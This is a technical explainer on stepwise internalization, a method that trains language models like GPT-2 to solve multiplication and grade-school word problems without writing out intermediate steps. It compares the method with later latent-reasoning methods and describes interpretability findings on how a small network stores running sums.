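# Stepwise internalization: training language models to reason without written steps

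## Explicit and implicit chain of thought, and the 2023 distillation method

Stepwise internalization is a way of fine-tuning a language model to answer multi-step problems without writing out its working. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, May 2024) introduced the method. CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. The model starts out writing every step, and training gradually removes the written steps. Six months earlier, Yuntian Deng, Stuart Shieber and four other co-authors had tried to reach the same goal with a more elaborate method, which trained one network to imitate the internal activity of another. Both methods address a limit of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer does a limited amount of sequential work for each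 piece of text it produces, and it can ordinarily do more only by writing more.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token can be a word or part of one, but in the multiplication problems below it is a single digit or symbol. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more), adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds to each position's vector a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the final layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it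 to the text and runs again.

The hidden states form a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Most of the early experiments used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model family, which has 12 layers in its Small version, 24 in Medium and 36 in Large.

Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each example slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the layers compute, to make the desired output more probable.

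Within the grid, information moves only upward and to the right. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer for further processing only if the model writes it down as the next token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives an upper bound on the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the bound is 4,490. For transformers in general, it grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a longer prompt adds very little.

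Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can do in sequence when it answers directly, and that writing T steps raises this limit to T. In their experiments, shallow transformers could not compose permutations, a task that probably requires serial work, until they wrote intermediate results. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the input only slightly extends what a transformer can compute, but a number that grows in proportion to the input lets it recognize every regular language, meaning every pattern that a finite-state machine can check.

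Written steps also give a model a place to store results. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models reason, describes attention units that pick up an interim result from the text so far and carry it into the next step. It also covers experiments in which models wrote rows of dots instead of steps and still solved hard problems. The dots give a model more positions to compute in, but they carry no result back to the first layer, so they add parallel computation without adding sequential computation.

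### Three ways to train on the same problem

Long multiplication solves 12 × 34 by adding 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360 to get 408. Deng's papers write every number backwards, lowest digit first. This makes the task easier because carries move from low digits to high ones, so the model can work out the units before the tens. In this format, the question x is 2 1 × 4 3, the steps z are 8 4 + 0 6 3, and the answer y is 8 0 4. For longer numbers, the steps also include the running total after each new row.

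*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) used these letters to distinguish three training conditions. In the no-CoT condition, the training data contain only questions and answers, so the model learns $P(y \mid x)$ and has to produce 8 0 4 straight after the question.

With explicit CoT, the data contain the steps as well and the model learns to write them, so the task breaks into two easier ones:

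$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

Implicit CoT lies between the two. The steps are available during training, but in use the model writes only the answer. Internal states, written $\hat{z}$, take the place of the written steps:

$$P(y \mid x) \approx \int P(\hat{z} \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, \hat{z})\,d\hat{z}.$$

A model with implicit CoT and a model with no CoT both take a question and output only an answer, but they differ in what they learned from.

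The middle option might work because written steps serve two purposes, as Deng, Choi and Shieber explain. In training they act as supervision, since 48 + 360 shows how to reach 408. In use they act as a scratchpad for intermediate results. Supervision requires the steps only in the training data, and the hidden states of a network with a dozen or more layers might hold 48 and 360 in place of the written scratchpad. Deng and colleagues described this in 2023 as replacing "horizontal" reasoning along the text with "vertical" reasoning up through the layers. The practical attraction was speed, since a product of two five-digit numbers took about 75 tokens of written steps, and GPT-2 with explicit CoT answered such questions at a seventh of the speed of GPT-2 without it.

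### Teacher, student and emulator

The 2023 method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns from the outputs or internal states of another (the teacher). The teacher is a GPT-2 model that has already learned explicit CoT. As its L layers process T tokens of written steps, they produce an L × T grid of hidden states, which contain whatever intermediate results the teacher has computed so far.

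In the first stage the student learns to answer from those states. It has as many layers as the teacher, and it receives one vector per layer, so the researchers had to choose L vectors out of the whole grid. They took the diagonal: layer 1 at the first step token, layer 2 at the second, and so on up to the top layer. The low end of the diagonal depends on very little of the working and the high end on nearly all of it. That matters for the next stage, where another network has to predict these vectors in order, from easy to hard. When the steps outnumber the layers, the diagonal skips tokens. The vector for layer l comes from column

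$$t_l = \min(\lfloor 1 + \Delta(l-1) \rfloor,\ T),$$

where Δ sets the stride. The choice of the diagonal was empirical. On four-digit multiplication with GPT-2 Small it gave 100% validation accuracy, against 84.4% for the top row of the grid, 57.6% for the bottom row and 29.9% for the first column. The selected vectors pass through a small trainable network and then replace the student's own hidden states at the position right after the question. The student trains to produce the answer from there, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

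At this point the student still needs a teacher to write the steps. The second stage removes that need by training an emulator, another network of the same depth that receives only the question. At each layer, the emulator predicts the corresponding teacher vector, and training minimizes the squared distance between the two. The emulator has to produce the information the teacher spread across many written tokens in a single column, with one vector per layer.

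This works for multiplication without changes because each problem has only one sequence of steps, but a word problem can have several. Deng and colleagues give the example of someone with 30 history books and 25 literature books. The written steps may contain 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the teacher's hidden states differ between the two. The emulator's only input is the question, which doesn't determine which order the teacher used. The prediction with the smallest squared error is therefore the average of the two vectors, which doesn't correspond to any valid sequence of steps.

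The remedy was to let the emulator predict a mixture: several candidate vectors at each layer, with a probability for each. When the researchers trained the mixture directly, it tended to collapse onto a few candidates. They therefore tied each candidate to a word, namely the token that the teacher had written at that point, so that one candidate stood for working that begins with "30" and another for working that begins with "25". The training objective became

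$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( \frac{\lVert \mathbf{z}_l - f(\mathbf{h}_l, c_l) \rVert^2}{2} - \log P(c_l = z_{t_l}) \right),$$

where $\mathbf{z}_l$ is the teacher's vector, $\mathbf{h}_l$ the emulator's own hidden state, $c_l$ the chosen candidate and $z_{t_l}$ the teacher's token. On grade-school word problems with GPT-2 Small, the mixture raised validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%.

In the third stage, the emulator's predictions replace the teacher's vectors as input to the student, and the joined system trains on the final answer alone, without written steps. This stage raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on word problems from 9.4% to 21.9% (an appendix to the same paper gives the starting figure as 11.2%). When the researchers froze the emulator and trained only the student, accuracy reached just 13.0%. Evidently the emulator's predictions had to move away from the teacher's vectors to become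 useful.

### What the method achieved

The method needed a lot of data. For multiplication, the researchers generated 808,000 training problems. For word problems, they started from GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark of grade-school mathematics with about 7,000 training problems, and had GPT-4 write about 400,000 more in the same style. They discarded those whose last equation did not match the stated answer. They trained the teacher on the equations without the surrounding sentences, to bring the number of step tokens closer to the number of layers.

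| Model and training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, no CoT | 29% | 1% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, implicit CoT | 97% | 10% | 20% |
| GPT-2 Small, explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium, no CoT | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| GPT-2 Medium, implicit CoT | 96% | 96% | 22% |
| GPT-2 Medium, explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 44% |

On five-digit multiplication, implicit CoT raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 2% with no CoT to 96%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the implicit system includes a second network, the emulator, but size alone does not explain the difference, since GPT-2 Large with no CoT scored 1%. On GSM8K the gain was only a few points, and explicit CoT was still about twice as accurate. The emulator slowed the implicit system to roughly 70% of the speed of no CoT.

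When GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, Deng and colleagues suspected that 12 layers were too few for the longer calculation. Yao, Du and colleagues found some general support for this idea in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to chain two, three or four facts without writing out the steps. The number of layers required grew linearly with the length of the chain, and the amount of training data grew exponentially. But too few layers cannot fully explain the failure on five-digit multiplication, since Deng, Choi and Shieber later reached 95% with the same 12-layer model by deleting steps gradually. The distillation method is a more likely cause. It passes on one vector per layer, so with 75 step tokens the diagonal lands on only about every seventh token in a 12-layer model, and about every third in a 24-layer model.

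Because each candidate vector in the mixture belonged to a word, the researchers could translate the emulator's choices back into text. Before joint training, this text resembled ordinary working. For a problem with the steps 10 × 2 = 20 and 10 + 20 = 30, it reproduced both equations exactly, but on harder problems it was partly wrong. After joint training, accuracy had roughly doubled, but the same translation produced strings of unrelated words such as "rewrite", "HELP" and "Greek". Nothing in this last stage of training had kept the vectors tied to the words. The strings were nearly the same for all four problems that the paper prints, so the differences between problems were probably now in the vectors themselves rather than in the choice of word.

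Later distillation methods closed much of the accuracy gap, mostly by giving the model extra passes. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network as both teacher and student. Before answering, the network feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input six times, and training aligns teacher and student only at the token before the answer. With GPT-2 Small, it reached 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for explicit CoT. *LoRi* (2026) also drops step-by-step matching and aligns only the main directions in which the teacher's hidden states move. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. It reached 68.13% on GSM8K, within 0.3 points of explicit CoT, and its reasoning took 141 milliseconds, compared with 964 for explicit CoT.

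Some of these newer systems are easier to interpret than the one from 2023. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined CODI and a related design and could recover the expected steps from the fed-back hidden states in up to 65–93% of the word problems that the models answered correctly. Both designs train on written steps for most or all of the process, which may be why their hidden states stay closer to words. But they still run extra passes before the answer, unlike a model that goes straight from 2 1 × 4 3 to 8 0 4. To train a model that does this, Deng, Choi and Shieber dropped the teacher and the emulator and changed only the training text.

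## How stepwise internalization trains a model, and what it achieved

Stepwise internalization begins as ordinary explicit CoT training. Each example has a question x, a sequence of m step tokens and an answer y, and training minimizes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1:m} \mid x),$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to every step token and every answer token. Deng and colleagues then delete tokens from the left end of the steps while training continues. After s(t) deletions the loss is

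$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{1+\min(s(t),m):m} \mid x).$$

The minimum accounts for short solutions, where s(t) can exceed m. Once s(t) reaches m, no steps remain and the model trains on the question and answer alone. The architecture and the problems stay the same throughout training, and no term in the loss specifies where the network should store the information it no longer writes down.

Deletions follow a fixed timetable:

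$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta \frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor.$$

Here t is the number of weight updates so far, T is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch. The brackets round down to a whole number. The main experiments use Δ = 8. With 808,000 multiplication problems in batches of 32, an epoch has 25,250 updates, so one more token is deleted about every 3,150 updates.

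For 12 × 34, with the digits reversed as before, training goes through seven stages:

| Stage | Steps the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1 the model starts with the 4 of 48, without first writing the 8. It still needs the 8 for the last digit of 408, so it has to compute it in its hidden states. By stage 3 it has to compute all of 48 this way, and by stage 6 it has to compute 360 as well. Each stage adds one token's worth of hidden work to a network that can already do the rest. Even at stage 6 the model writes the answer one digit at a time, so an 18-digit product still takes 18 passes through the network.

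### What the training costs

The multiplication problems in the experiments have much longer solutions than this. *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the code repository that Deng, Choi and Shieber published with their paper, includes 3719 × 3349 as a sample. Its steps are four rows (33,471, then 148,760, 1,115,700 and 11,157,000) and the running totals after the second and third rows. They take up 46 tokens, counting every digit, plus sign and bracket. Five-digit problems have 74 tokens, seven-digit problems 148 and nine-digit problems 246. Training removes eight tokens per epoch, so the last written step of a nine-digit problem disappears after about 31 epochs, and by then the model has processed some 25 million examples.

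The length of the chain grows quadratically with the number of digits, n, because the chain has n rows of at most 2n digits each, plus nearly as many running totals. All four token counts that Deng and colleagues report fit the formula 3n² + n − 6 exactly. They describe the growth as quadratic in one part of the paper, but as exponential where they list the amount of training required as a limitation. By the formula, a 20 × 20 problem has 1,214 step tokens and would need about 152 epochs. Longer problems also make each epoch slower. With Δ and the number of examples fixed, the total number of step tokens that the model processes grows roughly with the fourth power of n, which is far slower than exponential growth. Each experiment ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU for at most 200 epochs or 24 hours.

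### Keeping training stable

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and early experiments were unstable. Part of the instability came from the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights. Deng and colleagues used AdamW, which keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares and uses them to set the size of the next change. After a deletion, those averages are based on a loss that no longer applies, so the researchers reset the optimizer each time they removed another token.

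The other remedy, which they call removal smoothing, gives the model a little advance practice. The schedule sometimes deletes more tokens than it is due to:

$$s(t)^* = s(t) + o, \qquad P(o) \propto e^{-\lambda o}.$$

The extra number o is zero or a positive whole number. With λ = 4, it is zero about 98% of the time. In the remaining 2%, the model loses at least one token earlier than it otherwise would.

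To test these choices, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on 7 × 7 multiplication and changed one thing at a time. With the full method, accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero but soon recovered. Without removal smoothing, it fell to zero after about 50 tokens had been deleted and did not recover. Without optimizer resets, the same thing happened after about 100. Training also failed to converge when the schedule deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

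Deleting from the right did much worse than deleting from the left. The researchers suspect this is because it leaves the network fewer positions in which to do the hidden computation. When the first steps are deleted, the network can spread their computation over all the positions of the question. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so while those are still written out, the network can compute the missing steps only in the few positions between the end of the written steps and the start of the answer. The researchers did not test this explanation.

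The paper shows one training curve for each variant, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In an appendix, two 9 × 9 runs differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. One run learned the task and the other failed. The appendix presents this as a danger of aggressive deletion, but both runs deleted tokens at the default rate of eight per epoch. The 99% accuracy on 9 × 9 is therefore the result of a successful run, and the paper does not report how often runs succeed.

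Two other changes mattered less. Deleting tokens moves the answer closer to the question. Keeping the original position numbers avoids this shift and made training steadier, but it hardly changed the final accuracy. With the additions arranged as a binary tree, so that it added rows in pairs and then added the results, the model reached 95% accuracy on 9 × 9 but failed on 11 × 11.

### Multiplication

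The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 Small for each problem size and tested it on 1,000 new problems. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Speed is the number of problems answered per second, relative to the same model with no CoT.

| Training | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 | Speed on 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2023 distillation method | 97% | 10% | – | – | – |
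| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% | 1.00 |
| Explicit CoT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.09 |

On 9 × 9 problems, the internalized model was almost as accurate as explicit CoT and about 11 times as fast. Memorization cannot explain its accuracy, because the model trained on only 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers.

Oddly, accuracy was higher with nine digits than with five or seven. With 1,000 test problems, the difference between 95% and 99% is too large to be sampling error, so variation between training runs is the more likely cause. *Internalize CoT Step by Step* supports this explanation, since it lists the released 5 × 5 model's accuracy as 100%, compared with 95% in the paper.

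The method failed to remove all the steps at 11 × 11, where accuracy with no written steps was zero. A model from partway through training, which wrote only the later part of the working, still got 74% of the problems right and ran about four times as fast as explicit CoT. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's limited capacity. But they also cite 2023 work by Ruoqi Shen and co-authors, who taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without intermediate steps by mixing shorter and longer problems in the training data. A network of this size can evidently handle more than 11 digits, so the training procedure is a more likely cause of the failure than the number of layers.

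Direct training fails on 9 × 9 when every training problem has nine-digit numbers, as in these experiments, but that earlier result shows that it can work with a suitable mix of lengths. Stepwise internalization needs no such mix and is not specific to arithmetic. *MathGLM*, another 2023 project that trained on mixed lengths, did less well without steps. Its model with 100 million parameters (weights) scored 56% on 5 × 5, and its model with 2 billion scored 90%.

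GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in 2023, solved 4% of 4 × 4 problems without steps and none of the 9 × 9 problems even with them. This comparison is weaker because GPT-4 is a general-purpose model that had five examples in its prompt, whereas each GPT-2 had trained on hundreds of thousands of problems of the same type as those in the test.

Deng has since gone beyond nine digits. The model *gpt2-implicit-cot-multiplication-18-digits* is a 498 MB file, the expected size for GPT-2 Small, but it comes with no accuracy figure. A public demonstration, *Predicting Multiplication with GPT-2*, accepts numbers of up to 20 digits and shows the answers of models with implicit, explicit and no CoT side by side, but it also gives no overall accuracy. According to *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the demonstration's training data combine problems of different lengths so that one model can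 handle them all. Mixing lengths, as well as gradually deleting steps, may therefore contribute to any success on longer numbers.

### Grade-school word problems

GSM8K tests whether the method works when solutions differ from one problem to the next. The written steps are much shorter, with a median of 24 tokens in the test set, because the training data, reused from the 2023 experiments, contain only the equations. Deng and colleagues trained four models on 378,000 of these problems. They deleted all remaining steps once the schedule called for removing 39 tokens, after about five epochs.

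| Model | No CoT | Stepwise internalization | Explicit CoT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Both GPT-2 models also scored at least 10 points higher than the 2023 distillation method. The last column shows the share of the gap between no CoT and explicit CoT that stepwise internalization closed. That share was well over half for the GPT-2 models and less than half for Mistral 7B, a 2023 open-weight model with about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small.

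The method barely helped Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Phi-3 was the best of the four models at using written steps, but it gained only three points from internalizing them, which could be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. The paper doesn't explain why the gain was so small. A model's skill with written steps is a poor guide to how much of that skill it can internalize.

Deng and colleagues stress that Mistral's 51% beats the 44% GPT-4 scored when it had to answer directly. With written steps, GPT-4 scored 91%. As with multiplication, GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt, while Mistral had trained on a large collection of problems in the style of the test. A fairer baseline is Mistral trained on the same questions and answers with no CoT. It scored 38%, so training on written steps and gradually removing them added 13 points.

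### Later methods that reason in continuous vectors

Most later work on implicit CoT, such as CODI, gives the model extra passes before it answers. The model feeds its hidden states back into itself, and these states, often called continuous thoughts, replace the written steps.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, the closest descendant of stepwise internalization. Coconut, developed at Meta, keeps the curriculum and the optimizer resets, but replaces a whole reasoning step at a time with two continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, GPT-2 with six continuous thoughts scored 34.1%, compared with the 30% that Deng and colleagues had reported for stepwise internalization.

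Hao and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. A model trained to use continuous thoughts from the start, without a curriculum, scored 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model with no CoT. Keeping the curriculum but leaving out the continuous thoughts gave 21.6%. That version is a coarser form of stepwise internalization that deletes whole steps instead of single tokens, and it scored more than eight points below original stepwise internalization. They suggest that the token-by-token schedule and a few other tricks make the original easier to train. They left combining fine-grained deletion with continuous thoughts to future work.

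CODI replaced the curriculum with distillation. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network during training that must reconstruct each written step from the matching continuous thought, so each vector has to represent a particular step. The second network isn't needed after training. Wei and colleagues wanted to prevent a failure they had seen in Coconut, where using too many continuous thoughts made the vectors nearly identical and cut accuracy to 12.5%. They added SIM-CoT to Coconut for GPT-2 and to CODI for the larger LLaMA models, Meta's open-weight family. LoRi (June 2026), another distillation method, uses five continuous thoughts.

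The table gives GSM8K accuracy as these papers report it, with a range where they differ.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | LLaMA-3.2-1B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | 13–19% | 29–31% | 40% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30% | 19% | – |
| Coconut | 34–37% | 33–45% | – |
| CODI | 42–44% | 53–56% | 61% |
| SIM-CoT | 45% | 56% | 64% |
| LoRi | – | 55% | 79% |
| Explicit CoT | 41–44% | 58–62% | 72–77% |

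Stepwise internalization is no longer the most accurate way to solve word problems without written steps. On GPT-2, SIM-CoT scored 44.8%, slightly above explicit CoT's 42.7%. *LoRi* reports 79.3% on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, against 76.6% for explicit CoT, but LoRi trailed explicit CoT by a few points on LLaMA models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

The method's score of 19% on LLaMA-3.2-1B needs more caution. It is 12 points below the score of the same model with no CoT, so the curriculum apparently did harm. But the score comes from a single run by Shen and colleagues, who developed CODI. The SIM-CoT and LoRi papers report scores identical to the decimal on every test they share with the CODI paper, so they almost certainly copied them and did not run the method again. Shen and colleagues deleted eight tokens per epoch, the rate that Deng and colleagues recommend, so an overly fast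 schedule is not an obvious explanation. Still, one failed run is weak evidence, since changing the random seed was enough to ruin a 9 × 9 run. Reruns of Coconut on the same model also varied widely, scoring 33% in one paper and 45% in another.

Shen and colleagues also tried stepwise internalization on solutions written in full sentences. GPT-2 scored 3.2%, against 19.1% with no CoT, even though they deleted only four tokens per epoch. They attribute the low score to the greater length of the solutions, which averaged about 62 tokens. Length alone can't be the reason, since the method worked for 9 × 9 multiplication with 246 tokens. A more plausible explanation is that multiplication steps follow a fixed layout, so the same kind of digit is removed at the same stage in every problem. In full sentences, the twentieth token may be a number in one solution and "the" in another.

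The continuous methods need extra passes through the network to achieve their accuracy. Hao and colleagues timed GPT-2 at 0.03 seconds per word problem with no CoT, 0.09 with Coconut and 0.26 with explicit CoT. A model trained by stepwise internalization runs as fast as one with no CoT.

On some tasks the extra passes don't help. Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on ProsQA, which consists of logic puzzles about invented categories. The model has to find a chain of statements linking, for example, Tom to "lempus" among many statements that lead nowhere. Stepwise internalization solved 98.2% and Coconut 97.0%. Explicit CoT solved only 77.5%, barely more than the 76.7% with no CoT, because the model often wrote steps along a wrong branch and then got out of it by writing a link that was not in the puzzle.

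## How a trained network multiplies without writing steps

After stepwise internalization, a model has to do its intermediate calculations in its hidden states. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for these calculations in a very small network that multiplies two four-digit numbers. The team included Deng and Shieber, two of the method's inventors.

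The network has two layers with four attention heads each. Each head has its own rule for choosing which positions to read from. This was the smallest network in which the method worked, and 4 × 4 was the smallest problem size at which ordinary training failed. The researchers started from random weights instead of a pretrained GPT-2, so that earlier training could not explain the result. They used 80,800 problems and deleted eight step tokens per epoch. After 13 epochs the network got all 1,000 test problems right.

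An identical network trained on the same questions and answers, without steps, solved about 1% of the problems. It did no better on its training problems, so it had not memorized them. It got about 81% of individual digits right, and continuing training to 60 epochs changed nothing.

### The running sum

The written steps in these experiments multiply row by row, as in school. The same product can also come from working column by column. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that $a_0$ is the units digit of the first number and $b_1$ the tens digit of the second. The partial product $a_i b_j$ belongs in column i + j, and the column sum is

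$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j.$$

Adding the carry from the column to the right gives the running sum, $\hat{c}_k$. Its last digit is the answer digit $c_k$, and the rest is the next carry, $r_k$:

$$\hat{c}_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor.$$

For 12 × 34, the calculation goes like this:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
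|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits give 408. The running sum contains everything the network needs from a column, so it is a good quantity to search for. The answer digits alone are not enough, because once the network has written the 0 in the tens column, nothing in the text shows that a 1 must be carried.

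The 10 in the tens column also does not appear in the written steps, which are 48 and 360. A network that computes running sums has therefore reorganized the calculation rather than just reproducing the deleted steps internally.

### Finding the running sum in the hidden states

Bai and colleagues began by replacing one digit of a question with a random one and measuring how much the network's scores for each answer digit changed. They did this 1,000 times for every combination of input and output position. In multiplication, the hundreds digit of a factor can affect every answer digit except the units and tens. The internalized network showed this pattern, but the ordinarily trained one lacked the links between the low input digits and the middle digits of the answer.

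The researchers then tried to read the running sum directly with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This is too simple to do the multiplication itself. They fitted a separate probe for each of columns 2 to 6, using the hidden state from which the network produces that column's digit. The probes estimated the running sum much more accurately for the internalized network than for the other network.

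A probe can show that a network contains a quantity, but the network might not use it. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, tested for use in a different network, a six-layer transformer that had learned 4 × 4 multiplication after being trained without written steps. They copied a hidden state from one problem into the network while it was processing another. The two problems had the same or nearly the same column sum but different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other. If the network used the copied vector for its carry, the answer digit should change to match the copied carry. In the thousands column, it did so in 46% of cases when the vector was copied after the third layer and 84% when it was copied after the fifth.

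Because the column sums matched, the experiment cannot distinguish a stored carry from a stored running sum, but the network used the stored value in either case. Bai and colleagues report no comparable test on their network, so the evidence that it uses its stored values is less direct.

### Storing and fetching partial products

The attention weights suggest how the network computes the running sum. In layer 1, each head attends mainly to a pair of digits, one from each number, and the pair varies with the position. The hidden state at that position then carries information about their product. In layer 2, when the network is about to write an answer digit, the heads attend to the few positions that hold the products needed for that digit.

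The hundreds digit of the answer, for example, depends on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, and through the carry on the products in the two lower columns. At the position of $b_2$, one layer-1 head attends to $a_1$ and $b_1$, and another to $a_0$ and $b_2$. At the position of the first answer digit, two heads collect the pairs for the tens column. Layer 2 reads from both positions. These links form something like a binary tree, with the answer digit at the root and pairs of input digits at the leaves. The researchers could not determine how the network obtains $a_0b_0$, which has little influence on this digit.

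The same routing works for every problem because each digit place in a four-digit number is always in the same position. With only two layers, though, the network has to collect the lower partial products again for each digit of the answer. Layer 2 can read only what layer 1 has stored, so it can't reuse the running sum it computed for the previous digit.

### How the network represents digits

A layer-1 head that reads two digits produces a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit:

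$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j.$$

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the first digit. With ten possible values for each digit, there are a hundred possible outputs. When Bai and colleagues plotted them, they saw clusters that corresponded to the values of one digit. Within each cluster, the points for the other digit repeated the same layout on a smaller scale. The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. The average encodes the two digits, such as 3 and 4, but not yet their product, 12. A later step, presumably in the feed-forward network, must multiply them, and the study does not trace how.

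The vectors for single digits are also regular. Bai and colleagues could describe them well with six terms:

$$1,\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{10},\quad \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{5},\quad (-1)^n.$$

These are Fourier components, or simple waves. One pair repeats every ten digits and another every five, and the last term alternates between even and odd. In the median case, the six terms explained 99% of the variation between digits in the final hidden states, 95% in the output weights of the last feed-forward network, and 84% in the input vectors. The result for the input vectors is the least impressive, since the same terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers. The paper also reports a perfect fit after adding the remaining waves, but this is uninformative because the full set has ten terms and can fit any ten numbers.

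In three dimensions, the final hidden states form a pentagonal prism. The even digits lie on one pentagon, in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the odd digits lie on a parallel one, with each digit opposite the digit that differs from it by 5. This layout suits the task because each answer digit is the remainder of a running sum after division by 10. Whether the sum is odd or even, together with its remainder after division by 5, determines that digit. The ordinarily trained network showed no obvious pattern.

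Satariyan and colleagues found related shapes in their network. The input vectors for the digits lay in order of value around a circle, and the carry corresponded to an angle on a ring.

### Why ordinary training stalls

Bai and colleagues also tracked the error on each answer digit during training. The ordinary network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and the hundreds digit some time later. It never learned the four digits in between. Those four became the only remaining source of error, so they alone drove the changes to the weights, yet their error did not fall. The researchers describe this as a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

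The outer digits of the product are easy because the units digit needs only one partial product and the highest digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers. The thousands digit needs ten of the sixteen partial products, and a mistake in any of them can change it. A network therefore gains little accuracy on that digit until it has learned to collect nearly all ten.

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) class multiplication as a high-sensitivity task, meaning that changing one input symbol often changes the output. They build on earlier work showing that transformers can represent such functions on long inputs only with very precisely tuned weights, which training rarely finds.

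Other small networks learn in a similar order. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, trained a one-layer transformer to multiply five-digit numbers by a single digit, and it learned the first and last digits of the answer fastest. According to *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024), training directly on hard problems kept a network from learning the basic rules, so it did badly even when one factor had a single digit.

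### Teaching the running sum directly

If the ordinary network fails because it never learns to collect the right partial products, a hint about the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a small linear readout to two of the heads in layer 2 and trained each readout to predict the running sum at every answer digit. The total loss became

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2} \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k^h - \hat{c}_k)^2,$$

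where $z_k^h$ is the prediction from head h and λ sets the weight of the hint. The same two-layer network now reached 99% without seeing any written steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inward, and column 5 came last. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also read all the digits it needed for a column at once, so the two training methods do not lead to exactly the same solution.

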